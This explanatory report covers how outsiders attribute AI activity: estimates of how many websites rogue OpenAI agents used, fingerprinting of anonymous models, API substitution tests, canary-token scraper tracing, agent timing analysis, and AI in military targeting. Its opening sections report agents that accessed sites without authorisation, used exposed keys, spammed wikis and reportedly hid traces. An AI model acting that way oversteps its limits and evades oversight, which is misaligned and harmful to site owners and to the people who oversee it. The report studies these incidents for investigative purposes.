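| DeGraff | At least 10 | Sites where he found information left by the agents |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Sites with likely agent activity |
| CivAI | 18 | Previously undisclosed sites used between May and July |
| Von Arx's group | 23 | Previously unreported sites with credible finds |

The counts differ partly because they come from different times. DeGraff had found at least six sites when Inc. Russia described his work and at least 10 when he spoke to Reuters.

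The number of sites also depends on the standard for including one. In the same week, Axios reported that Von Arx's group had 10 additional sites in its updated report, Nolan reported at least 12, and Von Arx told Reuters there were 23. The group most likely published the finds it was surest of and kept a longer list of credible ones, though its report may also have grown between articles. Most of the Swarmchasers' finds consisted of a handful of posts, and a stricter investigator could reasonably leave some out.

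Investigators also have to decide what counts as one site. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DSEwiki, and provides their software. Investigators could count these as six websites or as one host.

Reuters could not verify each claim. Everyone it spoke to agreed that the number was above 10, and most lists shared a core of wikis, text-storage sites and the two university link shorteners. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be, because many of the investigators had started from the same DSEwiki strings, usernames and questions.

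Evidence from the sites' owners would be more independent, but there was little of it. The owners of the chemistry wiki, two Polish personal websites, the games wikis and a site about text-editing software did not answer Reuters. Vanderbilt said it was investigating. Axios reported that for most of the Swarmchasers' sites, the volunteers could read the agents' posts but had not traced them to any company. In some cases investigators found addresses on Azure, which is only weak evidence of a link to OpenAI.

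### Estimating the sites that nobody found

When two people have searched for the same things, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, let them go and see how many marked fish are in the next catch. If the first list has n1 entries, the second has n2, and m entries are on both, the estimated total is:

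N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

CivAI found 18 sites and Von Arx's group found 23. Reuters did not report how many sites both groups found, so this example uses an invented figure of 12. CivAI would then have found 12 of the Von Arx group's 23 sites, or 52%. If it also found 52% of all sites, the estimated total is 18 × 23 / 12 = 34.5, or about 35. The two lists together contain 18 + 23 − 12 = 29 different sites, which would leave about six that neither group found.

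The method assumes that being on one list does not make a site more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails here because both groups knew the DSEwiki posts, so both could find sites with the same strings more easily than sites without them. The overlap, m, is therefore too large, and since m is in the denominator, the estimate is too low.

The estimate could be far too low. Suppose the agents used 100 sites but left text resembling the DSEwiki posts on only 35. If two groups searched separately for that text and found 18 and 23 of those sites, about 12 would be on both lists. The formula would again give 35, which leaves out the other 65 sites because neither group could have found them with its method.

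Sharing finds makes this worse. Von Arx told Reuters that her group had "tallied up" credible finds, so the 23 may include other people's discoveries. If they included all 18 of CivAI's, the estimate would be 18 × 23 / 18 = 23, even if both groups had missed other cases.

False matches raise the estimate. If three of CivAI's sites and five of Von Arx's were mistakes, and each mistake was on only one list, removing them would give 15 × 18 / 12 = 22.5. So 35 would not be a safe minimum, although the undercount from a shared seed set is probably the bigger problem. Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there".

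### Searching a different kind of record

Searching other records can find cases that the DSEwiki strings would miss. Transluce, the research group that reported the attempted hack on the US Education Department's site, examined thousands of public requests to urlquery.net, a security service that opens links people submit and publishes a report on each. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, Transluce found traces of AI agents from as early as 6 March, two months before the earliest known attempt to edit a wiki.

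Transluce did not attribute all the activity it found to the same agents. Its cases included the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, Data USA (a public statistics site) on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) on 20 and 21 June. It noted similarities to the DSEwiki agents in the Data USA and AIHW cases, but said only that those agents may have been responsible.

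The AIHW case shows how a wiki message can be matched to a security scan report. On 21 June an agent calling itself ResearchHelperY asked on DSEwiki for AIHW data on prescriptions in Victoria. Majid and colleagues reproduce this message and describe a urlquery report of a program that read AIHW's monthly prescriptions workbook. Many health researchers presumably use that workbook, so the topic alone would be a weak clue. But they have little reason to open it through a security scanner, and the dates of the two records fit.

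A statement from OpenAI supports the match. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company said on 28 September that its models had accessed the websites of AIHW and three other Australian government bodies without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI could check its own logs instead of comparing strings, so its statement is an independent test of the outsiders' method, though only in one case.

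Majid and colleagues spent 48 hours on their investigation and used only public data. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that Asymmetric counted 55 targeted websites between March and 20 September. These websites included those of the Mayo Clinic (a US hospital group), the International Energy Agency and the CDC (the US public health agency). Smalley also reports that most of the data the agents collected was public.

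The Indian Express (2026) calls these 55 websites "additional", but at least one, the FBI's crime data site, was already known from DeGraff's report three weeks earlier. Smalley writes that the agents "accessed data" from all 55, while The Indian Express writes that they "probed" them. A request in an archive shows that someone asked for a page, but it doesn't show whether the site returned anything. For some requests, such as those for configuration files on a climate website, Majid and colleagues found attempts but no sign of success.

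Their report also describes agents changing tools and methods within days, according to The Indian Express. This variety made the agents' activity harder to recognise and group together, so a search based on one week's patterns could easily miss activity from the next.

### What OpenAI's count adds

Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a larger number at the end of September. The company said that by 26 September it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

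OpenAI's figure and the outside counts measure different things. OpenAI counts organisations, and one organisation may run several websites. OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. Its categories include the use of exposed passwords or keys and "agent spam", its term for posting on other people's sites. A site where agents only read public data could be among Asymmetric's 55 without meeting these criteria. But OpenAI's review covers its training and testing in general, so it can include agents that had nothing to do with DSEwiki.

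A notice doesn't prove a breach either, because TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) says OpenAI also alerts organisations when it can't tell whether the information was meant to be public. When the Financial Times asked about Asymmetric's findings, OpenAI said most of the activity involved "routine research tasks", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The SEC said the agents had accessed no private information. The CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic did not respond.

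Von Arx's 23 sites and Asymmetric's 55 add up to at most 78 different sites, so if each site belongs to one organisation, more than 20 of the organisations that OpenAI notified are on neither list. Other public findings account for some of these, including DSEwiki and Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The rest probably left no public trace or went unrecognised outside OpenAI.

OpenAI has probably missed cases too. It is working backwards month by month through about 50 petabytes of logs, using AI systems to narrow down the candidates before human investigators see them. One month into the review, it expected to send more notices.

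Comparing OpenAI's list with the outsiders' would give a much better capture-recapture estimate than comparing two searches based on DSEwiki, because OpenAI can search its own logs. But the two lists are not fully independent. When Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* first appeared on 9 September, the University of Toronto said only that it was looking into the matter, but shortly afterwards it said that OpenAI had been in touch. Leitner also first heard from OpenAI, in an unsigned email, a few hours after Reuters had shown the company its findings. If OpenAI added such sites to its list because outsiders had found them, the overlap would again be too large and the estimate too low.

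## Identifying a model from its outputs and timing

String matching can connect two websites to the same agents, but it doesn't identify the model those agents run on. For that, investigators need a trait that differs between models. They have practiced this many times on anonymous previews, in which a developer lets the public use a model without saying who made it.

Some previews appear on comparison sites, where visitors rate answers from competing models. In 2024 a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on one such site, the LMSYS arena, and users suspected that it came from OpenAI. Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, reported that an error message confirmed this by exposing details of OpenAI's platform. Other previews appear on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to models from many companies.

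### How outsiders identified Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 without a developer's name. It was free and quickly became the most used model there. Users had a practical reason to ask who ran it, because the provider was keeping their prompts, according to The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers*.

The first useful clue to an unknown model's identity is its tokeniser, which cuts text into the short pieces, called tokens, that the model reads. Developers choose different sets of tokens, so a sentence in Thai might become 20 tokens in one model and 30 in another. Services usually report the token count because they charge by it. An outsider can therefore send the same texts to an unknown model and to known ones, and compare the counts.

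A developer known as unclecode tested Ox Alpha, an AI coding model of unknown origin, with a tool he had built to identify anonymous services. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of nine probes, including all four token counts. No other developer's best candidate matched more than two of the four. Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, had released GLM-5.3 six days before Ox Alpha appeared. Unclecode warned that a match showed only shared infrastructure, since a company can run two models on the same system. Other testers suspected Xiaomi, and one reading of the token counts suggested an encoding from OpenAI.

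The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* describes a larger test that the research firm CTGT published on 24 August. CTGT found that Ox Alpha's token counts matched those of Zhipu's GLM-5 series for all eleven texts it tested, which included emoji, Thai, Korean and Arabic. It also found that Ox Alpha accepted a temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) of at most 1.0, which matched Zhipu's documentation and ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI. Ox Alpha also returned the same unusual error message about incorrect role information as the GLM models that Zhipu hosts.

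The eleven matches amount to one piece of evidence, because two models that share a tokeniser will match on every text. Testing more texts reduces the risk of confusing two similar tokenisers, but another developer could still have built the model with Zhipu's tokeniser, since Zhipu had released earlier GLM models for anyone to download. The error message is better evidence of who ran Ox Alpha, because it probably comes from the hosting software rather than the model, but a company that forwarded requests to Zhipu's servers could have passed on the same message.

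CTGT also examined style and found that five of Ox Alpha's 76 answers to sensitive prompts opened with the Chinese state's official phrasing. Such phrasing is common in Chinese developers' training data, so it suggests that the developer is Chinese but is weaker evidence of which company it is.

Zhipu confirmed on 26 August that the model was its own. A Zhipu stock-exchange filing lists it as "GLM-5.3-Flash (Ox-Alpha)". The outsiders had correctly identified the developer and the model family, but unclecode's closest match, GLM-5.3, was a different member of that family. They could not have tested Ox Alpha against GLM-5.3-Flash because Zhipu had not yet released the model under that name.

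Investigators had reason to suspect Zhipu before any test, because it had previewed an earlier model, GLM-5, on OpenRouter in February under the name Pony Alpha. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, davedean (2026) used release timing to narrow the candidates for that earlier model. OpenAI and Anthropic had just released new models, and people expected GLM-5 that month. This kind of reasoning helps an investigator set prior odds and decide which models to test first.

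### Comparing samples of answers

Investigators can also compare an unknown service's answers with those of a reference model, a copy whose identity is certain. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so asking the same question many times produces a spread of answers, and the spread differs between models. Investigators send the same prompts to the service and the reference model, then test whether both samples could have come from one distribution.

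Bruckner (2026) argues in *One Token Is Enough* that very short answers are enough to identify a model. The study's fingerprints come from one-word answers, such as a random number or a favourite colour.

A standard measure of the difference between two distributions, P and Q, is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two independent answers from P, y and y′ are two from Q, and E is the average over many pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are. If the models behave identically, answers from different models are on average as similar as answers from the same one, and the result is zero. The result grows as the models' behavior differs more.

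Two of Zhipu's models make a small example. When Bruckner's study asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GLM 5 answered 42 all 28 times, according to *GLM 5 Behavioral Fingerprint*. *GLM 5.2 Behavioral Fingerprint* gives 25 out of 29 for the later model. Let k be 1 if two answers are both 42 or both something else, and 0 otherwise, and treat the observed shares as the true probabilities. Two answers from GLM 5 always match, so the first term is 1. Two answers from GLM 5.2 match with probability 0.862² + 0.138² = 0.762, and one answer from each model matches with probability 0.862. So:

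MMD² = 1 + 0.762 − 2 × 0.862 = 0.038

To judge whether 0.038 is large, the investigator can repeatedly split all 57 answers at random into groups of 28 and 29 and count how often the difference is at least as big. That happens only when all four answers other than 42 land in the same group, which is about 11% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the investigator could not conclude that the models differ, even though they do.

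The colour question looks more useful. GLM 5's most common answer was blue (15 of 29), while GLM 5.2's was cerulean (9 of 28). The data cover 15 combinations of question and language for each model. A fingerprint that uses all of them can reveal differences that any single question would miss.

### Substitutes behind a paid service

Researchers developed many of these tests to check whether a paid service runs the model it advertises. A reseller can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model, and the customer sees only text. By 2024, researchers were using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of how much two sets of samples differ, to detect such substitutions. A provider that switches models for only some requests is harder to catch.

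Let P now be the advertised model, Q the substitute and q the share of requests that go to the substitute. The customer receives answers from a mixture of the two, and the squared MMD between the honest service and the mixture is:

MMD²(P, (1 − q)P + qQ) = q² × MMD²(P, Q)

If the provider replaces 10% of the answers, the squared difference is 1% of what it would be if all of them were replaced, so detecting the replacement takes far more answers.

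*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to detect this kind of partial substitution with as few paid requests as possible. The investigator runs a copy of the advertised model locally, generates many answers to each prompt, and ranks the paid service's answer among them by some score. If the service is running the advertised model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so a cluster of ranks at one end is a sign that it is running something different. The method is designed for prompts that look like ordinary use, because a provider that recognises a test can send it to the genuine model. Bruckner's one-word questions would be easier to recognise.

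A failed test doesn't prove substitution. The 2025 test looks for any change in behaviour, which could also come from hidden instructions, further training or quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory). In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that honest providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways, so some of them will fail a test that reacts to every difference. Their method adjusts for temperature and then looks for answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give.

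Mei and colleagues tried this on real providers of two model families. The method met their standard for false alarms on all 26 endpoints they call "plain honest". It needed a few hundred requests to detect a substitute model answering 10% of them. The requests cost cents, so a journalist or volunteer with a suitable computer and a copy of the advertised model could run the test.

Twenty-six honest services is still a small sample. If one in ten honest services would fail the standard, a random sample of 26 would contain no failures about 6% of the time. Before publicly accusing a company, an investigator should therefore repeat the test and rule out the innocent explanations.

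### Self-descriptions, imitators and missing references

A model can't reliably look up where it came from, so when asked for its name, its answer depends on its training and on the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before the user's message. Ox Alpha's system prompt included an instruction not to reveal its origin, and an operator could just as easily instruct a model to give a false name.

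Hunter Alpha, another anonymous model, appeared on OpenRouter in March 2026. In tests by Reuters, it described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, but it would not name its developer. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same date. This made DeepSeek a candidate worth testing, but several developers could have stopped collecting data that month.

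A model may also repeat another model's date or name. Developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, and the new model can pick up the older one's phrasing and typical answers. An output test may then match the unknown model most closely to the older one, and an investigator could name the wrong company. A tokeniser test is less prone to this mistake because distillation doesn't change how a model splits text into tokens. If the answers resemble one company's model and the token counts resemble another's, distillation is a plausible explanation.

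Outsiders have no reference sample of an unreleased model, but they can show that it differs from every model they tested or, as with Ox Alpha, that it resembles a known family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu later released the weights (the numbers that define a model) of GLM-5.3-Flash. Anyone with enough computing power can now use them to make the full comparison.

Investigators of the DSEwiki posts were in a worse position because they could not question the agents or see the prompts that had led to the posts. Without those prompts, they would not have known what to enter into a reference model, even if they had the right one.

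### Following text from a website into a chatbot

Website owners can plant text and see where it later appears. A canary token is a unique string that a site shows to only one visitor, so if it appears elsewhere, the owner can tell which visitor passed it on.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten slots for details such as a home town, and every visiting scraper (a program that copies web pages) received its own set of these details, called tokens. The researchers attributed visits to the same scraper if they shared a browser or bot name and came from the same network. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies, and 18 gave answers that contained tokens.

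A chatbot that repeats a home town shown only to one scraper has probably received text from that scraper. Coincidences are possible, so Seiden and colleagues ignored any link based on a single token and excluded ambiguous matches, including numbers that a chatbot might have produced for other reasons.

They estimate the chance of accidentally matching one particular scraper on two tokens at about one in a million, based on at least 1,000 possible values for each token. But an average site had 592 distinct visitors, so the chance that two details made up by a chatbot would match at least one of them is about 1 in 1,700. If each token had 4,761 possible values, the length of the shortest real list, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. Chatbots also favour common names when they invent details, which makes a coincidence more likely than either figure.

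A better reason for confidence is that companies publicly acknowledge ten of the bot names that the method linked to their chatbots, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT. Other links were not publicly documented. For example, Perplexity and Qwen returned text that the sites had shown to Googlebot, the scraper for Google's search engine. Those visits came from Google's own network, so an impostor is unlikely. Six of the 18 chatbots returned text that the sites had shown to visitors identified as ordinary browsers.

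Such a link is strong evidence that text shown to a particular visitor ended up in a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's company ran the scraper. Google collected the text that Qwen repeated, and Qwen could have obtained it from Google's search results or through an intermediary.

The link also doesn't show which model a product uses. Copilot, Duck.ai and ChatGPT all use OpenAI's GPT models, but the study linked each to a different scraper. The study was short and most likely captured chatbots searching the web while they answered, so the link is not evidence that a developer trained a model on the text.

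After the researchers took some of the sites offline and told bots to stay away from the rest, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content from them. A token in a chatbot's answer may therefore come from an old copy of a site. The four chatbots that returned no tokens may also have visited the sites, since a chatbot can read a page without repeating its content.

### What posting times can show

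Timing is useful when investigators cannot question a model. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used it to investigate which accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, acted autonomously and which were directed by a person. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at intervals to check the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that a person stepping in would make the timing less regular.

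Li measured how regularly an agent posted with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.7, which gives 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.2, which gives 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

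Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and placed the rest between the two.

These figures depend on autonomous agents posting on a regular schedule, which is doubtful. Moltbook's instructions set four hours as the minimum time between checks, and an agent can check without posting. If an agent checks exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). This is 0.71 for an agent that posts at half its checks, and falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of them. Many agents that run without human intervention would therefore be left out of the autonomous group.

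The agents that Li did classify as autonomous don't fit the theory well either. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but checks at least four hours apart allow only about six checks a day. An agent could post twice per check, but the gaps between its posts would then be very uneven. The regular accounts may have run on another timer, which a person could have set.

The platform's shutdown in the middle of the study is a more serious problem. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the same paper, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. Li removes gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the gap caused by the shutdown.

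Li's method can class an agent as human-influenced even if it posts exactly every four hours apart from one 68-hour gap. If the agent has 20 gaps in total, their mean is 7.2 hours and their standard deviation is 13.9 hours, so it scores 1.9. Over the two weeks of the study, any agent on a four-hour schedule that made at least five posts and was active both before and after the shutdown would score above 1. Unless Li corrected for the shutdown, the 54.8% figure is probably too high.

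Li's main check on the method may have the same flaw. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But any agent that posted both before the shutdown and soon after the restart has a long gap in its record, so its timing looks irregular whether or not a human operated it. Elsewhere in the paper, Li describes autonomous agents as coming back first. Li also acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on.

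Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, studied the same platform and argue that outsiders cannot classify any single post as autonomous or human-directed, because the agent's owner could always have written a hidden instruction asking for that text at that time. They accept that a reaction is more likely to be autonomous if it comes faster than a person could write and send an instruction. But this is limited evidence, since the owner could have told the agent in advance to react to such events.

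Their argument rules out certainty, but timing could still change the probabilities. Estimating by how much would require a sample of agents whose owners had disclosed their instructions.

Timing is better evidence that accounts are connected. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the first part of Li's study. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Independent accounts would be very unlikely to comment so close together that often by chance. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. Their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, which Li concedes is evidence against a single operator.

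Shared outages can also suggest that one service depends on another. Netcraft, an internet security company, found that copycat websites offering access to Ox Alpha had the same outages as the free service. The sites were probably forwarding requests to Zhipu's model instead of running their own. The outages are evidence of where the answers came from, but they do not identify the sites' owners.

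## Why military AI use is harder to verify than an air strike

In the DSEwiki case, investigators could read text that the agents had produced. After an air strike, they have craters, footage and metal fragments, from which they can learn a lot about the weapon but almost nothing about the software used to choose the target. They usually locate the footage, work out the time, identify the munition and establish who fired it. A missile attack on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a good test of whether AI involvement would show at any of these steps.

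On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attacks on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, while Iranian media reported at least 175 deaths. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader.

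### From footage to the missile's owner

The Associated Press located one video of a missile hitting a building by comparing a flat roof, power lines and vehicles in the footage with satellite images. Frankel, the agency's reporter, notes that the camera was next to the school and that smoke was already rising near it. The video therefore shows a hit on the neighbouring compound, and the link to the school needs further evidence.

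Investigators can use shadows to work out the time. They calculate the sun's height above the horizon with the formula tan(elevation) = object height / shadow length, so a two-metre post with a two-metre shadow means the sun was at 45 degrees. In Minab in late February, the sun reaches that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which it was. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, applied this kind of analysis to footage of the damaged school. In *Two Waves of Bombing*, it concluded that missiles had apparently hit the school in the first of two waves.

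The munition took longer to identify. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a munitions research consultancy, initially had only satellite images and pictures of the aftermath. He told Reuters that several explosive weapons had struck at nearly the same time, probably from the air, and that investigators would generally want to see remnants. After the video emerged, Trevor Ball of Bellingcat recognised the missile in it as a Tomahawk.

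Iran also released photographs of fragments. The New York Times matched them to pieces of Tomahawks photographed in Yemen, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*. The portal, an archive of weapon remnants, had supplied the comparison images. Such a match is good evidence of what the fragments are, but not of where they were found, and Iran had an obvious interest in the location. The video helps establish the location because the Associated Press had independently worked out where it was filmed.

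The United States is the only party to this war known to have Tomahawks, but President Trump blamed Iran. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) found that his claim contradicted the open-source findings. Coast FM's *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* reports that Jenzen-Jones also ruled out the Soumar, an Iranian cruise missile that some people online had proposed. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had published footage of Tomahawk launches that day. The footage shows that the US was using the weapon, but not where any particular missile landed.

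In *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, Stewart and Ali used a different kind of evidence, accounts from sources, who said that the US and Israel had divided Iran between them and that US forces were attacking targets in the south. Two US officials also told them that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible for the school strike. DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026) lists Human Rights Watch, The New York Times, CNN and the BBC among those whose analyses also pointed to US forces, though they used much of the same imagery.

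Within two weeks, outsiders had a strong case for where the strike hit, which weapon was used and which force fired it, and AI had not come up at any step. A Tomahawk flies to the target someone has programmed into it, whether a person or an AI system proposed that target. On DSEwiki, by contrast, anyone could see that AI agents were involved, but it was hard to find out who ran them.

### What officials have said about the targeting

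The Pentagon announced a formal command investigation on 13 March, under a general from outside CENTCOM, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The Pentagon had not released a report by 21 September, when the Los Angeles Times published accounts from officials directly involved in the inquiry. They spoke anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew.

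These officials described a series of smaller failures. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one. A military database still listed the school as an IRGC facility. Staff entered the site into Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged" as one of those recommended for the first day. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. It is a decision-support system, which ranks, summarises or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. The officials said some CENTCOM staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated information. The Pentagon had also cut CENTCOM's civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

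Outsiders can check the claim about outdated information against commercial satellite images, which show that walls and entrances separating the school from the base were apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. Outsiders have no similar evidence for the claim about Maven, so they have to rely on the officials. Several people with direct knowledge of an inquiry are a good source, but a military may prefer to blame software rather than its officers.

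Palantir has the opposite interest. It said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It did not deny in that statement that Maven handled the target. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. That makes it more plausible that the earlier version lacked such a check, although a company might add one after any accident.

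A second official review seems to have stalled. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* both relayed a CNN report from July, so they count as one source. Sputnik is also a Russian state outlet. According to CNN, the Pentagon had not authorised the last phase of its damage assessment, which was supposed to look for causes and could explain how the site became a target.

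### Where AI can enter the process

The kill chain is the US military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, released in July 2026, divides the chain into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, produced it with the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI and its social effects.

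The report describes a hypothetical attack. An army's software scans satellite images for unusual activity and flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre. The army tracks every phone that enters the area, and a program intercepts and translates a text message containing the words "launching soon". Another program links the phone to a man called Christo and rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing force at seven out of ten, based on his contacts, posts and movements. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Software then examines a drone's video, labels objects as boxes or crates, and classifies the people loading them as men of military age.

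Christo, the two warring countries, the score and the three minutes are fictional, and the report calls its story simplified. Its six stages are the creators' own scheme and do not copy any state's formal procedure. The report does present as fact that advanced militaries use these kinds of technology, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Investigators can therefore use the report as a list of places to look for AI, but not as evidence that AI was present at any of them in a particular strike.

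The school in Minab was a fixed site already listed in a database, so, unlike in the invented attack, nobody needed to track a phone or score a person to find it. The known role of AI began later, when staff entered the site into Maven.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, described the process leading to a strike as several kinds of algorithm "chained together" in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. An official who says AI was not involved may therefore be referring to only one program, such as the one that recommends targets, even though another translated the messages or labelled the images. Outsiders usually see none of these earlier stages, because the strike is the first to happen in public.

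### Three meanings of "AI was used"

Within days of the strike, much of the coverage focused on whether Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had selected the school, according to the essay *Kill Chain*. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon a different question, which was how much AI was used in the strikes. "AI was used" could answer either question, because it can mean that AI processed data somewhere in the campaign, that it proposed or ranked this target, or that it determined the outcome.

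AI almost certainly processed data in the war on Iran, since CENTCOM's commander has confirmed that his forces used AI tools (Jones and Kinsella, 2026, *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*). But this establishes little, because armed forces use AI for so many things. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists translation, training exercises and maintenance schedules among them, and notes that the US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites more than 200 use cases. Forces could use AI every day of a campaign without it playing any part in a given strike.

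For Minab, the officials' account supports the claim that AI proposed or ranked the target, with some ambiguity. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) had noted that Maven was reportedly supplying targeting information but that it was unclear exactly how. The officials' later account adds that this site was in Maven. But "emerged as one of the recommended" targets does not specify whether the software produced the recommendation or staff made it with the software's help. The account also doesn't suggest that AI mistook a school for a base. People had misclassified the site years earlier, and that error was carried into the software.

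To claim that AI determined the outcome is to claim that the missiles would not have hit the school without it. Verifying this requires a comparison with what people would have decided by themselves, which nobody can observe because the war happened only once.

Whether AI caused a wrongful strike can depend on how many targets planners would have finalised without it. Suppose planners could finalise 400 targets by the deadline without AI and 1,000 with it. If 1% of the sites on the list are wrongly classified and nobody catches the mistakes, they would hit four wrong sites without AI and ten with it. AI would have caused six wrongful strikes without being any worse than people at judging a single site. A school in 50th place on the list would have been a target either way, while one in 700th place would have been a target only with AI.

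The IRGC's naval division was high on CENTCOM's list, which suggests that planners without AI would also have picked the Minab compound. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists for Iran from hours of staff time to several minutes, but a few more hours would not obviously have changed the list.

If people working without AI would have caught half of the mistakes, the school in 50th place would have had an even chance of surviving. The evidence on this point is mixed. A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The error remained for years, which is a reason to doubt human checking. On the other hand, people may look harder at a site when they are about to attack it, unless they believe that software has already checked it. This tendency to trust a machine's output,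 called automation bias, is among the concerns in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

The comparison also depends on what "without AI" means. If the White House would have demanded 1,000 targets in a day anyway, staff without Maven would have been even more rushed. But AI contributed to the rush if the White House made that demand only because Maven made it feasible. Public accounts don't show which is closer to the truth.

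US commanders distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, Task & Purpose reports in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. This distinction concerns who has the authority to decide. A program with no authority can still determine the outcome if officers approve whatever it recommends. It is also possible for a program to control a weapon without changing the outcome, because a person would have done exactly the same.

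One older case comes closer to showing that AI changed the outcome. In 2019, US forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system's image recognition, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The software can be compared with people watching the same area, although someone might still have spotted the vehicle a minute later. The role of AI became public only seven years afterwards, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and no outside investigator could have found it by examining the wreckage.

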